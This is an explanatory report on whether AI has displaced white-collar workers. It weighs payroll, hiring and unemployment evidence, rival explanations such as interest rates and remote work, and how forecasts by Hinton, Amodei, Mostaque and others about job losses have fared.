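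The prediction marked wrong was that open-source AI would fade while American companies kept their best methods secret. In mid-2026 the leading Chinese open models were three to six months behind the best closed ones and far cheaper. One commenter objected that the best closed models were still well ahead and that investors were clearly betting on their lead. The grader conceded that this was a fair point about whether the companies have a lasting advantage, but seems right to have kept the verdict on the narrower claim that open models would fade. The grader had also said in advance that a gap of more than 18 months for two generations of models in a row would reopen the verdict.

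Aschenbrenner's AGI prediction remains open until the end of 2027. With a year left, METR's finding that Anthropic's researchers still use AI mainly as an assistant counts against it. He also predicted that the US government would start a formal AGI project by 2027 or 2028, which could remain open until the end of 2028.

One person graded the scorecard, with Claude doing much of the research and drafting. The grader runs a website that tracks such predictions, and so benefits from the attention. He or she disclosed both facts and invited corrections. At least one correction is needed, because a table comparing forecasters lists 2040 as the median from the survey of 2,778 AI researchers, but that survey's median for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 2047.

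Another judgment was out of date within weeks. Aschenbrenner had suggested that AI companies would reach $100 billion a year in revenue, and the grader did not give him credit because the most generous estimate in March 2026 was $60 billion. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic had reached $100 billion between them.

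## How to tell whether AI has displaced white-collar workers

AI displaces a worker when an employer uses it for work that the employer would otherwise have paid that person to do. The worker may be an employee who gets laid off or an applicant who never gets hired. AI companies' revenue doesn't show whether this has happened. Nobody can observe how many jobs there would have been without AI, so researchers have to infer displacement from other measures.

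### Five measures, from capability to layoffs

The least direct measure is what AI can do. Researchers start from O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of the tasks in each occupation, and rate whether a language model could do each task or greatly speed it up. Economists call an occupation "exposed" if current AI can do a large share of its tasks, or if people use it for a large share of them. Bookkeeping clerks and receptionists are highly exposed, while cleaners are not. These ratings show where displacement could happen, not whether it has. The most widely used ratings also rely on GPT-4 to assess tasks, so they may miss abilities AI has gained since 2023.

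Data on how people use AI is more direct evidence of displacement than estimates of what AI could do. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude by task, and by whether users hand the task over or work on it with Claude. In March 2026, Anthropic found that actual use covered only a fraction of what AI could do in theory. Even heavy use doesn't prove displacement, because a firm whose programmers work faster may employ fewer of them or take on more projects. The index also covers only one company's products.

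Displacement should appear in hiring before layoffs, since leaving a post empty is easier than dismissing someone. Job advertisements give the quickest figures, but they are noisy. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) put the gap in postings between the most and least exposed occupations at 29% in September, down from 40% in July. AI's effect on jobs is unlikely to have changed that much in two months. Employers may also advertise posts they have little intention of filling. Payroll records are better evidence because they show who started work.

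Employment and unemployment figures, broken down by occupation and age, come closest to measuring what most forecasters predict. But official US statistics count people as unemployed only if they have no job, are available for work and have looked for it in the past four weeks (workers awaiting recall from a layoff don't need to have looked). A graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a café counts as employed. The official survey also assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so a graduate who has never had a job has no occupation in the data and can't raise the unemployment rate of occupations exposed to AI.

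Layoff announcements are the only one of these measures in which employers name AI as the cause. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted about 55,000 job cuts that American employers linked to AI in 2025, or 4.5% of the total, according to Clubic's *L'IA n'a pas détruit le marché du travail*. Partway through 2026 the share was about 17%, or nearly 50,000 cuts (CBS News' *This is the main reason some college grads are struggling* (2026)). The increase may reflect how employers choose to explain layoffs as much as the effects of AI, since blaming AI can sound better to investors than admitting to past over-hiring. Sam Altman said in February 2026 that some firms were blaming AI for layoffs they would have made anyway. The count can also be too low, because it leaves out firms that stop hiring without announcing layoffs.

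### Comparing exposed and less exposed occupations

Most studies compare employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI, before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Suppose employment had been growing at the same rate in both groups, and then grew by 2% in the more exposed occupations and 6% in the others. The estimated effect would be minus four percentage points. Subtracting one growth rate from the other removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as a general slowdown, but not the effect of other changes that hit the more exposed occupations harder, which researchers call confounders.

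In the best-known study of this kind, Stanford University's *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records from ADP, which handles pay for firms with more than 26 million American workers. Their sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that stayed in the records from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI and compared workers of the same age.

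Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026. In the other three groups it grew by about 10%. The ratio of the two is

0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81

so young people's employment in exposed occupations was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace. This doesn't mean that 19% of them lost their jobs. The actual fall was 11%, and growth elsewhere accounts for the rest of the gap. If a graduate takes a job in a warehouse instead of one in customer service, the gap widens from both sides although the number of young people in work stays the same. Total employment in the age group fell by only 1.9%.

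The gap had been 15% in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and across all ages, employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample. The researchers therefore found no sign of widespread job losses. The gap among young workers came from slower hiring rather than from more of them leaving or losing their jobs, and base pay hardly changed.

The strongest evidence that AI is involved is that employment of young workers fell in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude, but not in those where they mostly work alongside it. The link between automation and falling employment also weakened steadily with workers' age. Higher interest rates or poorer schooling wouldn't obviously produce this pattern. Employment of the most exposed young workers fell most in the states that use Claude most, by about 19%, although those states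 may differ in other ways, such as having more technology firms. According to a policy brief from SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford, other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain.

### Other explanations for the gap

Interest rates are the most common rival explanation. The Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT, and economists at Google blamed them for the Stanford result soon after it appeared (Fortune (2026)). But AI-exposed occupations are on average less sensitive to interest rates than others, because the most sensitive include construction jobs. Adjusting for this sensitivity barely changed the estimate, and the gap kept widening after rates had peaked. The test isn't conclusive because it estimates sensitivity from rate changes before 2020 that mostly affected goods-producing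 industries. It may miss how higher rates hurt technology firms that depended on cheap funding.

Firms also hired unusually fast after the pandemic. American employers added 491,000 jobs a month in 2021 and 2022, 166,000 in 2023 and 2024, and fewer than 10,000 in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (2026). A firm that hired too many people can shrink by not replacing those who leave. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still got similar results after excluding computer occupations and technology firms, which are the most obvious candidates for overhiring.

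Some of the trends began before ChatGPT. Early in the pandemic, when office staff could work from home, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose relative to the least exposed, by about 13 percentage points by mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points, of which roughly 13 only reversed the earlier rise. A study that started in mid-2020 would therefore greatly overstate AI's effect. The remaining 17 points are harder to attribute to the pandemic, because relative employment had already returned to its pre-pandemic level by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and then kept falling.

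The Stanford researchers also estimated the gap between the most and least exposed groups while allowing for other differences between occupations. These estimates come from firms that stayed in the records from 2018:

| Differences allowed for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | −18 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 |
| Remote work | −15 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9 |
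| All three | −8, not statistically significant |

Allowing for education changes the estimate most. If AI is best at the kind of knowledge that people learn from textbooks, this adjustment removes part of AI's own effect, and 18 points is the better estimate. But something else may have hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, in which case 9 points is better. The payroll data can't show which explanation is right.

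It is also unclear how well ADP's clients represent the country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in ADP's records but only 2 points, and possibly zero, in the American Community Survey, a large official survey. The two sources agree much better on professional, information and financial services, where the gap was 23 points in ADP's records and 21 in the survey. They disagree about education, health and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights the survey. The agreement on business services is probably more important for forecasts about office work, though the survey's figure for them could be anywhere from 7 to 35 points.

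AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people for exposed jobs, but by less than the headline figure of 19%. The summary *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) lists reasons to suspect AI but doesn't claim to have measured its effect.

### Other studies of jobs and hiring

The Budget Lab at Yale University looks for displacement by tracking the occupational mix, the share of workers in each occupation. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, workers would move out of the most vulnerable occupations and the mix would change unusually fast. The Lab's researchers reported broad stability in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release in an article for Brookings, a think tank. Clubic reports that the pace of change was similar to that in the early years of office computers and the internet. *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*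 (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the Lab's analysis of October 14, 2026 again found no clear link between AI use and employment. This method would detect mass displacement but could easily miss slower hiring of people in their early twenties.

Two other analyses found that office employment had shrunk, but neither isolated the effect of AI. Moder and Pommer's *AI and the US labour market*, written for the European Central Bank, estimates that between 2019 and 2025 American employment fell by more than 4% on average in occupations at high risk of replacement by AI, while it rose by 13% in low-risk occupations. The comparison starts three years before ChatGPT's release, so it also includes the effects of the pandemic and other changes in those years.

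In *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the Burning Glass Institute, a labour research group, and RAISE US compared white-collar employment in the United States with its earlier trend. They reported 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than there would have been if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attributed the decline to firms not hiring, rather than to layoffs. But the gap between employment and its trend includes the effects of every cause, not only AI, and the researchers accept that interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it.

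The fall of 700,000 also makes the Stanford finding of continued growth in exposed occupations less reassuring. That finding comes from firms that survived and remained in ADP's records for five years, and employment at these firms grew faster than in the country as a whole. The two results don't contradict each other, though, because white-collar jobs and exposed occupations aren't the same group.

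Studies from other countries give mixed results. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations about their use of chatbots, instead of inferring it from their occupations, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They found no significant effect on either, and ruled out average effects larger than 1%. This is good evidence about people who already had jobs, but weaker evidence about applicants whom firms didn't hire. The surveys also date from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents came into wide use.

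The Banque de France found in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. This resembles the Stanford result. French official statistics also show that employment of 15- to 29-year-olds in the computing sector fell by 7.4% in the year to the end of 2025. The sector's output was still growing, so a slump in demand is an unlikely explanation, but the figures don't show whether AI was doing the work.

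In a November 2026 study, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Youth hiring in Canada had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, so at least part of the decline in youth hiring must have another cause.

In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) looked for an effect of AI on recent American graduates by comparing their unemployment rate in June, July and August 2026 with the same months of earlier years. They used the summer months because many graduates look for their first job then. They found no spike, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but this broader rate also showed no significant increase in 2026. Unemployment among recent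 graduates includes people who have never worked, whom unemployment by occupation leaves out. But the data come from the official household survey, in which recent graduates are a small group, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

### Peter McCrory's analysis

In July 2026, Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, published an analysis that news reports treated as a rebuttal of the company's chief executive, who had warned in 2025 of unemployment between 10% and 20%. McCrory used official employment data and 18 months of Anthropic's research to compare workers whose jobs contain many tasks that people use Claude to automate with workers in less exposed jobs. He found "no relative deterioration" in the exposed group's unemployment (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*).

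McCrory's explanation is that AI's abilities are still very uneven. Every occupation in the Labor Department's database includes tasks that Claude doesn't handle. People who know a field well also get better results from Claude and recover better from its mistakes. He didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the following year.

The comparison is a good way to test whether AI is pushing experienced office workers out of their jobs, and it suggests that AI is not. But it can't rule out displacement among people looking for their first job, because they have no previous occupation to compare. In the Stanford data, the whole adjustment came through hiring, which could leave unemployment among existing exposed workers unchanged, so the two results are compatible. McCrory acknowledged that hiring of young workers in exposed roles had softened over the past year, according to IBTimes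 UK's *'Sugarcoating the Risk'*.

His measure of exposure is also based on Claude, so it may misjudge occupations whose workers mostly use other AI tools. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its product doesn't destroy jobs, though its chief executive had been arguing the opposite. An analysis of unemployment up to mid-2026 can't refute a warning about later years.

### What the official totals can hide

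The US unemployment rate fell from 4.1% in October 2026 to 4.0% in November, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures in IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November*. Among graduates aged 25 and over, it was 2.6% in October (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *The Employment Situation*, 2026).

Recent graduates are doing worse. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York put the unemployment rate for people aged 22 to 27 with at least a bachelor's degree at 5.2% in the third quarter of 2026. That was the lowest rate in more than a year, but well above the 3.6% of March 2019. *College graduate unemployment eases* (2026) reports that 42.5% of recent graduates with jobs that quarter were in occupations that don't usually require a degree.

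From 1990 to 2018, recent graduates had a higher unemployment rate than workers as a whole in only eight months, but their rate has been higher in every month since January 2021, according to UA.News' *42% of recent US graduates work in jobs not requiring a degree*. January 2021 was almost two years before ChatGPT's release, so AI can't have started this problem, though it may have made it worse.

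A low overall rate is weak evidence about new entrants because there are so few of them. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and about 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in November 2022. An 11% fall in those jobs is therefore at most

0.10 × 0.57 × 0.11 ≈ 0.6%

of all jobs in the sample. Even if the same proportions held nationally and none of these people found other work, unemployment would rise by only about 0.6 percentage points. Since employment in the whole age group fell by 1.9%, the loss after counting gains in other occupations is less than 0.2% of all jobs. Analysts at Goldman Sachs estimated in 2026 that AI had raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 points, which is too small to stand out from other changes.

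Total unemployment can also stay low when employers create very few jobs, if fewer people are competing for them. The American labour force was about 1.04 million smaller in November 2026 than a year earlier, which economists attribute partly to retirements and tighter immigration. But there is little sign that discouraged job seekers are accumulating outside the labour force. The number of people outside it who said they wanted a job fell by 547,000 in November, to 5.5 million.

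Young people also suffer when firms stop hiring for reasons unrelated to AI, because experienced workers can keep their jobs. Exposed occupations more often require a degree, so more of their new workers start at 22 or later. A general hiring freeze could widen the gap at the ages the Stanford team studied, even if AI had no effect. However, the team found a similar gap in jobs that don't need a degree and among 18- to 21-year-olds, which suggests that this isn't the whole explanation.

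Remote work is another possible cause, since managers find it harder to train beginners from a distance. Researchers at the New York Fed estimate that remote work explains 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic. For graduates under 29, the average rate rose from 3.1% in 2017–2019 to 3.7% in 2022–2025, so remote work would account for about 0.4 points of the 0.6-point rise. Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence that graduates' unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations where people can work remotely. The Stanford estimate fell only from 18 to 15 points after allowing for remote work, but another study, based on online professional profiles and job advertisements, found a much larger reduction.

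If a general hiring freeze were the main cause, the gap should narrow as hiring recovers. American employers added about 86,000 jobs a month from January to October 2026, several times the 2025 figure. But the gap among young workers in ADP's records was wider in June than a year earlier. This is evidence against a hiring freeze as the main cause, but not against remote work, which has outlasted the pandemic.

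## How forecasts of white-collar job losses have turned out

The forecasts of large white-collar job losses that have come due have failed, but the most serious warnings, about national unemployment, run until 2030. The best-documented failure is Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other medical scans. Hinton is a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, and won a Nobel Prize in 2024.

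### Hinton and the radiologists

Hinton made the forecast at a conference called Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence, according to Data Skeptic. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said, because it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. The New Republic also quotes the hedge that followed, which many accounts leave out: "It might be 10 years, but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

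The economist Gans, who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over reading scans from his advice to stop training radiologists. The advice makes sense only if reading scans is most of a radiologist's job, so that hospitals would need few of them once AI could do it. Hinton didn't state that assumption, but it is the part of the forecast that concerns employment.

Hinton's deadline was late 2021, or late 2026 if we include his hedge. A post titled *Does anyone know of any AI-related predictions by Hinton?* takes the longer deadline to mean that by November 2026 deep learning should be able to replace radiologists completely, except where the law requires a doctor. This reading goes further than Hinton's words, though not much further than his advice implied.

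The number of American radiologists has grown. Imaging Technology News (2024) reports a 17.3% rise between 2014, two years before the forecast, and 2023, from 30,723 to 36,024, based on doctors enrolled with Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans. Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, puts the growth over the past ten years at about 10% (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*). In May 2026, 7,469 radiology jobs were open, 1,470 of them for more than 60 days.

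Hospitals did not take Hinton's advice. They offered 1,449 radiology training positions in 2025, up from 1,090 in 2010, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions*. The training often takes five or six years, so a doctor who started in 2016 would have qualified around Hinton's first deadline and found plenty of work. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* reports that average pay was more than 48% higher in 2025 than in 2015. José Luis del Cura, who heads a Spanish hospital's radiology service, said in Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos* that the number of radiologists in Spain had risen and demand for them had risen even more.

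Some evidence that commentators cite against Hinton is less relevant because it concerns radiologic technologists, who operate the scanners and whom Hinton didn't mention. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, reports that the San Francisco Bay Area has roughly 600 fewer technologists than one would expect for its size.

The prediction about reading scans did better than the one about jobs. In 2017, a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Issue Number One (2026) counts 25 approved AI radiology products on the American market in 2016 and 253 new approvals in the past year. But most of these products look for a single finding in one type of image. About 60% of the models are for stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, conditions that account for only a minority of scans.

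So the prediction was true of some findings by 2021 but false of reading scans in general. It is less clear whether it had come true by late 2026, because Mousa's evidence stops in 2025 and newer models may cover much more. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the whole forecast as missed because AI had not displaced radiologists by about 2021. That test leaves out the hedge, but the forecast has also failed it at the longer deadline.

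### The reasons Hinton gave for his error

Hinton first backed away from the forecast in May 2025, when he told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction (AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*). He explained more fully on the Big Technology podcast in June 2026, where he called the forecast "a bad prediction" and gave two main reasons (transcript, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, 2026).

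One reason is that demand for health care is elastic: people use much more of it when it gets cheaper. AI helps radiologists read scans faster and more cheaply, so doctors order more scans. The other reason is that Hinton "didn't know enough about radiologists and what they do". He based his view of the profession on a former student with a medical degree who "didn't particularly like people" and took a job only interpreting scans.

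Mistaking one task for the whole job explains the error better than elastic demand does. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that staff radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest supervising scans, advising other doctors, teaching and checking orders. One reader of Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work remotely and do little besides read images. The share may be higher today, but Hinton's student still wasn't typical.

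Elastic demand could explain a decade of growth only if AI had made reading scans much cheaper, and there is little sign that it did. One investigation estimated that only 48% of radiologists used AI in 2024. In a 2025 survey of people who had begun using or testing it in radiology, 19% reported a high degree of success. Case loads still rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because Americans were getting older and more of them had health insurance.

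Reading is also only part of the cost of a scan. Suppose it makes up a third of the cost, AI reduces reading time by 30%, and hospitals pass on the whole saving. The price then falls by 10%, but the number of scans would have to rise by

1 / 0.70 − 1 ≈ 43%

to keep radiologists as busy with reading as before. That is a lot to expect from a 10% price cut.

Hinton's mechanism has worked before, though mainly through shorter waits. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, the typical wait for an emergency patient's X-ray report fell from 76 hours to 38. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year. Imaging per 1,000 insured Americans grew by 60% between 2000 and 2008, and Mousa reports no layoffs. AI could have a similar effect once hospitals use it more widely.

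Hinton still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, with radiologists consulted on "a few very tricky cases". According to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, he thinks he underestimated the time needed by about a factor of three, which would move his deadline from five years to fifteen, or about 2031. His revised forecast does not cover employment. When the podcast's interviewer asked whether there would be more or fewer radiologists than today, he said, "I don't know for sure."

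He also recalled the original remark as "just a lecture at a hospital" and not a public statement. He had said the same thing at a hospital, but the version that spread was recorded on video at the conference.

### Altman's agents and Mostaque's screen jobs

In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote that AI agents "may" join the workforce that year, though he didn't predict that anyone would lose a job. AI Forecast Ledger counts his forecast as a miss. "Undecidable" would be a better verdict, because Altman did not say how many agents, in how many firms, would count as joining the workforce. By December 2025 some programmers were giving whole tasks to agents, but most office workers were not. If "may" means a probability of 20% to 60%, the log-score penalty for a miss would be only 0.3 to 1.3 bits.

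Emad Mostaque, who founded the image-generation company Stability AI, made a bolder forecast in 2025. He said that for any job "on the other side of a screen", AI would "probably be able to do it better, faster, and cheaper by next year" (full wording in Taylor's collection). "By next year" could mean the start of 2026, but a fair scorer would wait until the end of that year.

Mostaque's forecast has a few weeks left and has almost certainly failed. He said "any job", so a single job that people still do better, such as AI research, refutes it. If "probably" means a probability of 55% to 90%, his penalty under a logarithmic score will be 1.2 to 3.3 bits.

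Mostaque's claim was about capability, so employment figures could not have confirmed or refuted it.

### Amodei's warning about entry-level jobs

Dario Amodei's best-known warning came in May 2025, when he told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. That window opened in May 2026 and closes in May 2030. Lichtenberg paraphrases the warning, so the word "could" may not be Amodei's own.

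The warning contains two claims, and one could come true without the other. In the Stanford payroll data, young people's jobs in exposed occupations were no more than 5.7% of all jobs. If half of those jobs disappeared and nobody who lost one found other work, unemployment would rise by at most

0.057 × 0.5 ≈ 2.9%

of the workforce. Added to the November 2026 rate of 4.0%, that gives about 7%. So unless "entry-level" covers many people over 25, unemployment of 10% would require AI to displace experienced workers too.

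The claim about entry-level jobs is hard to test because no official statistic counts them. The Stanford figures are a reasonable substitute, and they show an 11% fall in young people's AI-exposed jobs, or roughly 3% a year. The number of those jobs would have to fall by about 16% a year to halve between June 2026 and May 2030.

The unemployment claim is much easier to check. The American labour force has roughly 170 million people, so a rise in unemployment from 4% to 10% would add about 10 million unemployed people, and a rise from 4% to 20% would add about 27 million. No such rise has happened, but the claim is still open because the forecast window has three and a half years left.

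The word "could" makes Amodei's warning very hard to refute. If it means a 20% chance, he would be penalized only 0.3 bits under a logarithmic score if unemployment is low in 2030. A 20% chance of high unemployment would still be a good reason for governments to prepare. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for expanded unemployment insurance in a scenario with 10% unemployment, but that doesn't show how likely the company thinks the scenario is.

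Amodei hasn't given a probability in his later statements either. In January 2026 he described AI as a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he argued that people whose jobs were 90% automated would do the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive. In June he said that significant and lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology". The May and June statements may both be sincere, but they suggest different outcomes for employment.

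McCrory forecast in July 2026 that AI would not noticeably raise unemployment within a year. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, the latest figure he had, and has since fallen slightly. His forecast will be right if unemployment hasn't risen by July 2027. A rise would make it wrong only if AI was the cause, which researchers may not agree on by then.

McCrory and Amodei disagree about timing and scale, as IBTimes UK observed. But McCrory's forecast ends almost three years before Amodei's window, so both forecasts could be correct.

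### Anthropic's three scenarios for 2030

Anthropic published a more detailed account of possible job losses in September 2026. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models an American economy with two groups of workers. "Cognitive" workers, who have management, professional, sales and office jobs, are exposed to AI, and everyone else is not. About 62% of workers are in the cognitive group.

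The researchers calculate the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by multiplying the share it can do by how widely people use it for those tasks. AI automates some of these tasks and helps people with the rest. Automation reduces the demand for cognitive workers, although new tasks replace some of the lost work. Workers who lose their jobs then look for new ones, mostly outside cognitive work, and unemployment rises if they lose jobs faster than they find them.

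| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can do × how widely people use it | 20% × 20% | 30% × 40% | 50% × 60% |
| Share of all tasks affected | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of affected tasks automated outright | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for each one automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | None |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Change in cognitive employment since mid-2026 | −0.5% | −3.9% | −21.5% |
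| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

AI capability is 2.5 times higher in the extreme scenario than in the modest one, but the share of tasks affected is 7.5 times higher and the share automated is 13.5 times higher (27% against 2%). Two people could therefore agree closely on how capable AI will be in 2030 and still expect very different numbers of lost jobs.

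Unemployment reaches Amodei's range only in the extreme scenario. That scenario assumes that AI is capable and rapidly adopted, that no new tasks emerge for people, and that changing occupation is about four times as hard as in the modest scenario. The model can't be used to test his claim about entry-level jobs, because it treats all cognitive workers alike.

Korinek and colleagues write that the scenarios "are not predictions" and assign them no probabilities. But The National's *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (2026) opens with the claim, attributed to Anthropic, that more than one in five white-collar workers could be unemployed within four years. The actual figure is 17.9%, less than one in five, and comes only from the extreme scenario. The article explains this a few paragraphs later. None of the three scenarios should be scored as an Anthropic forecast.

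According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, outside economists who reviewed a draft disagreed about how realistic it was. Some considered the extreme scenario closer to a thought experiment, others thought the modest scenario understated effects already visible in the data, and some doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all. The model leaves out advances in robotics and the further job losses that can follow when unemployed people spend less, either of which could make the outcome worse.

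The researchers also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI would be able to do and how widely people would use it. When they ran the answers through the model, the median result was 4.6% unemployment in 2030, almost the same as in the substantial scenario. About one respondent in ten gave answers in line with the extreme scenario.

### Forecasts due from 2027 to 2030

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said in 2025 that models "capable of automating any white-collar job" were "near guaranteed" by 2027 or 2028. He then added "near guaranteed end of decade", so it is unclear which date he was nearly certain of. On the stricter reading, the deadline is the end of 2028. If "near guaranteed" means 95%, the penalty for a miss would be 4.3 bits. Lifland and colleagues think such AI could well arrive even before 2028, so Douglas may be right. Like Mostaque, he predicted what AI would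 be able to do, not how many people would lose their jobs.

People who expect little effect on jobs should meet the same standards. Most years pass without an economic upheaval, so their forecasts should get little credit for being right early on. Their forecasts can also be so weak that almost no outcome would prove them wrong. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, doesn't expect the share of Americans in the labour force to fall by more than half by 2029. AI could cause the worst unemployment in American history without proving him wrong. His other claim, that the economy won't grow by more than 15% in any year up to 2029, is slightly riskier, because Anthropic's extreme scenario has growth of 15.4% in the last of those years.

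Guive Assadi's forecast is much more useful because the event, the deadline and the upper limit on the probability are all clear. In 2025 he gave a probability below 30% that American unemployment would exceed 10% for any six months in the following five years. He and Amodei agree if Amodei's "could" means 20% or 25%, although their forecasts sound directly contradictory. Even 30% is high by historical standards. Korinek and colleagues note that annual unemployment peaked slightly below 10% after the 2008 financial crisis and at about 8% during the pandemic.

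| Forecaster | Forecast | Deadline | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCrory | No noticeable rise in unemployment because of AI | July 2027 | A clear rise, concentrated in exposed jobs |
| Taylor Lunt | AI won't substantially speed up software projects | End of 2027 | Firms finishing comparable projects much faster |
| Douglas | AI able to automate any white-collar job | End of 2028 | One such job that AI can't do |
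| Barnett | No halving of labour force participation, no growth above 15% | End of 2029 | Either event |
| Amodei | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs gone, unemployment of 10% to 20% | May 2030 | Neither event, though "could" limits the penalty |
| Assadi | Less than a 30% chance of six months above 10% unemployment | 2030 | Six months above 10% |
| Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027* | AI able to replace more than half of humans | 2030 | AI still unable to do most people's jobs |

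One forecast that AI would have little effect has already held up. After Hinton's talk, Gans and his co-authors wrote in *Prediction Machines* that five roles for people in medical imaging would remain "at least in the short and medium term", including interpreting the machine's output and overruling it. The book left open whether radiologists or other specialists would fill those roles, so it gets credit for its account of the work but not for predicting a shortage of radiologists.

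Herpfer concludes from radiology that most jobs are probably reasonably safe in the medium run, as long as AI doesn't leap to something like AGI. This exception makes the forecast nearly impossible to score, since the people who predict mass job losses also expect such a leap.

### Why better AI has not yet meant fewer jobs

Forecasts of what AI would be able to do were often too cautious in 2025 and 2026, while forecasts of job losses came due and failed. One reason is arithmetic. If AI takes over a share *s* of the work in a job, each worker can produce

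1 / (1 − *s*)

times as much. With *s* at 36%, the share of radiologists' time spent on images, the answer is 1.56. If AI read every scan perfectly and the rest of the work per scan stayed the same, hospitals would need the same number of radiologists only if they did 56% more scans. Growth of that size is possible, since imaging per patient grew by 60% after hospitals switched from film.

If *s* is 90%, as in Amodei's example from May, each worker produces ten times as much. Employment then falls unless customers want ten times the output, which is plausible for some kinds of software but hard to imagine for payroll or tax returns. So radiology, though good evidence about jobs that AI partly automates, is weak evidence about jobs that it automates almost entirely.

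How much extra output customers want also varies by industry. Hinton's example of inelastic demand is the call centre, since people won't make many more calls about their bills just because answering them is cheap. He expects AI to replace all call-centre workers, but gave no date in that exchange. The interviewer replied that AI now handles simple requests such as password resets, while staff spend longer on difficult calls and add more value to the business. If firms won't pay for that extra time, employment in call centres should fall well before it does in radiology.

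Reliability is another obstacle, because AI that does well on a test may do worse at work. Radiology models can lose as much as 20 percentage points of accuracy on images from a hospital that did not supply the training data. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding.

People may also use a tool badly. In 1998, American regulators approved software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms (breast X-rays), after trials in which doctors using such software did better than doctors alone. By 2010, clinics used it on about 74% of American mammograms. But researchers who examined 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics found that the clinics with the software did 20% more biopsies and did not detect more cancer. In a separate trial, specialists with the software caught barely half of the cancers, while specialists without it caught 68%. Many seemed to assume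 that an unmarked image showed no cancer. Today's models are far better than that software, but doctors can still rely on them too much.

Laws, insurance and payment rules further slow the adoption of AI. Medicare and Medicaid (the public insurer for poorer Americans) pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading. Many malpractice insurers won't cover a diagnosis that software made alone, because one fault could harm thousands of patients. Developers who retrain an approved model have to get it approved again, so the products in hospitals lag behind the best AI.

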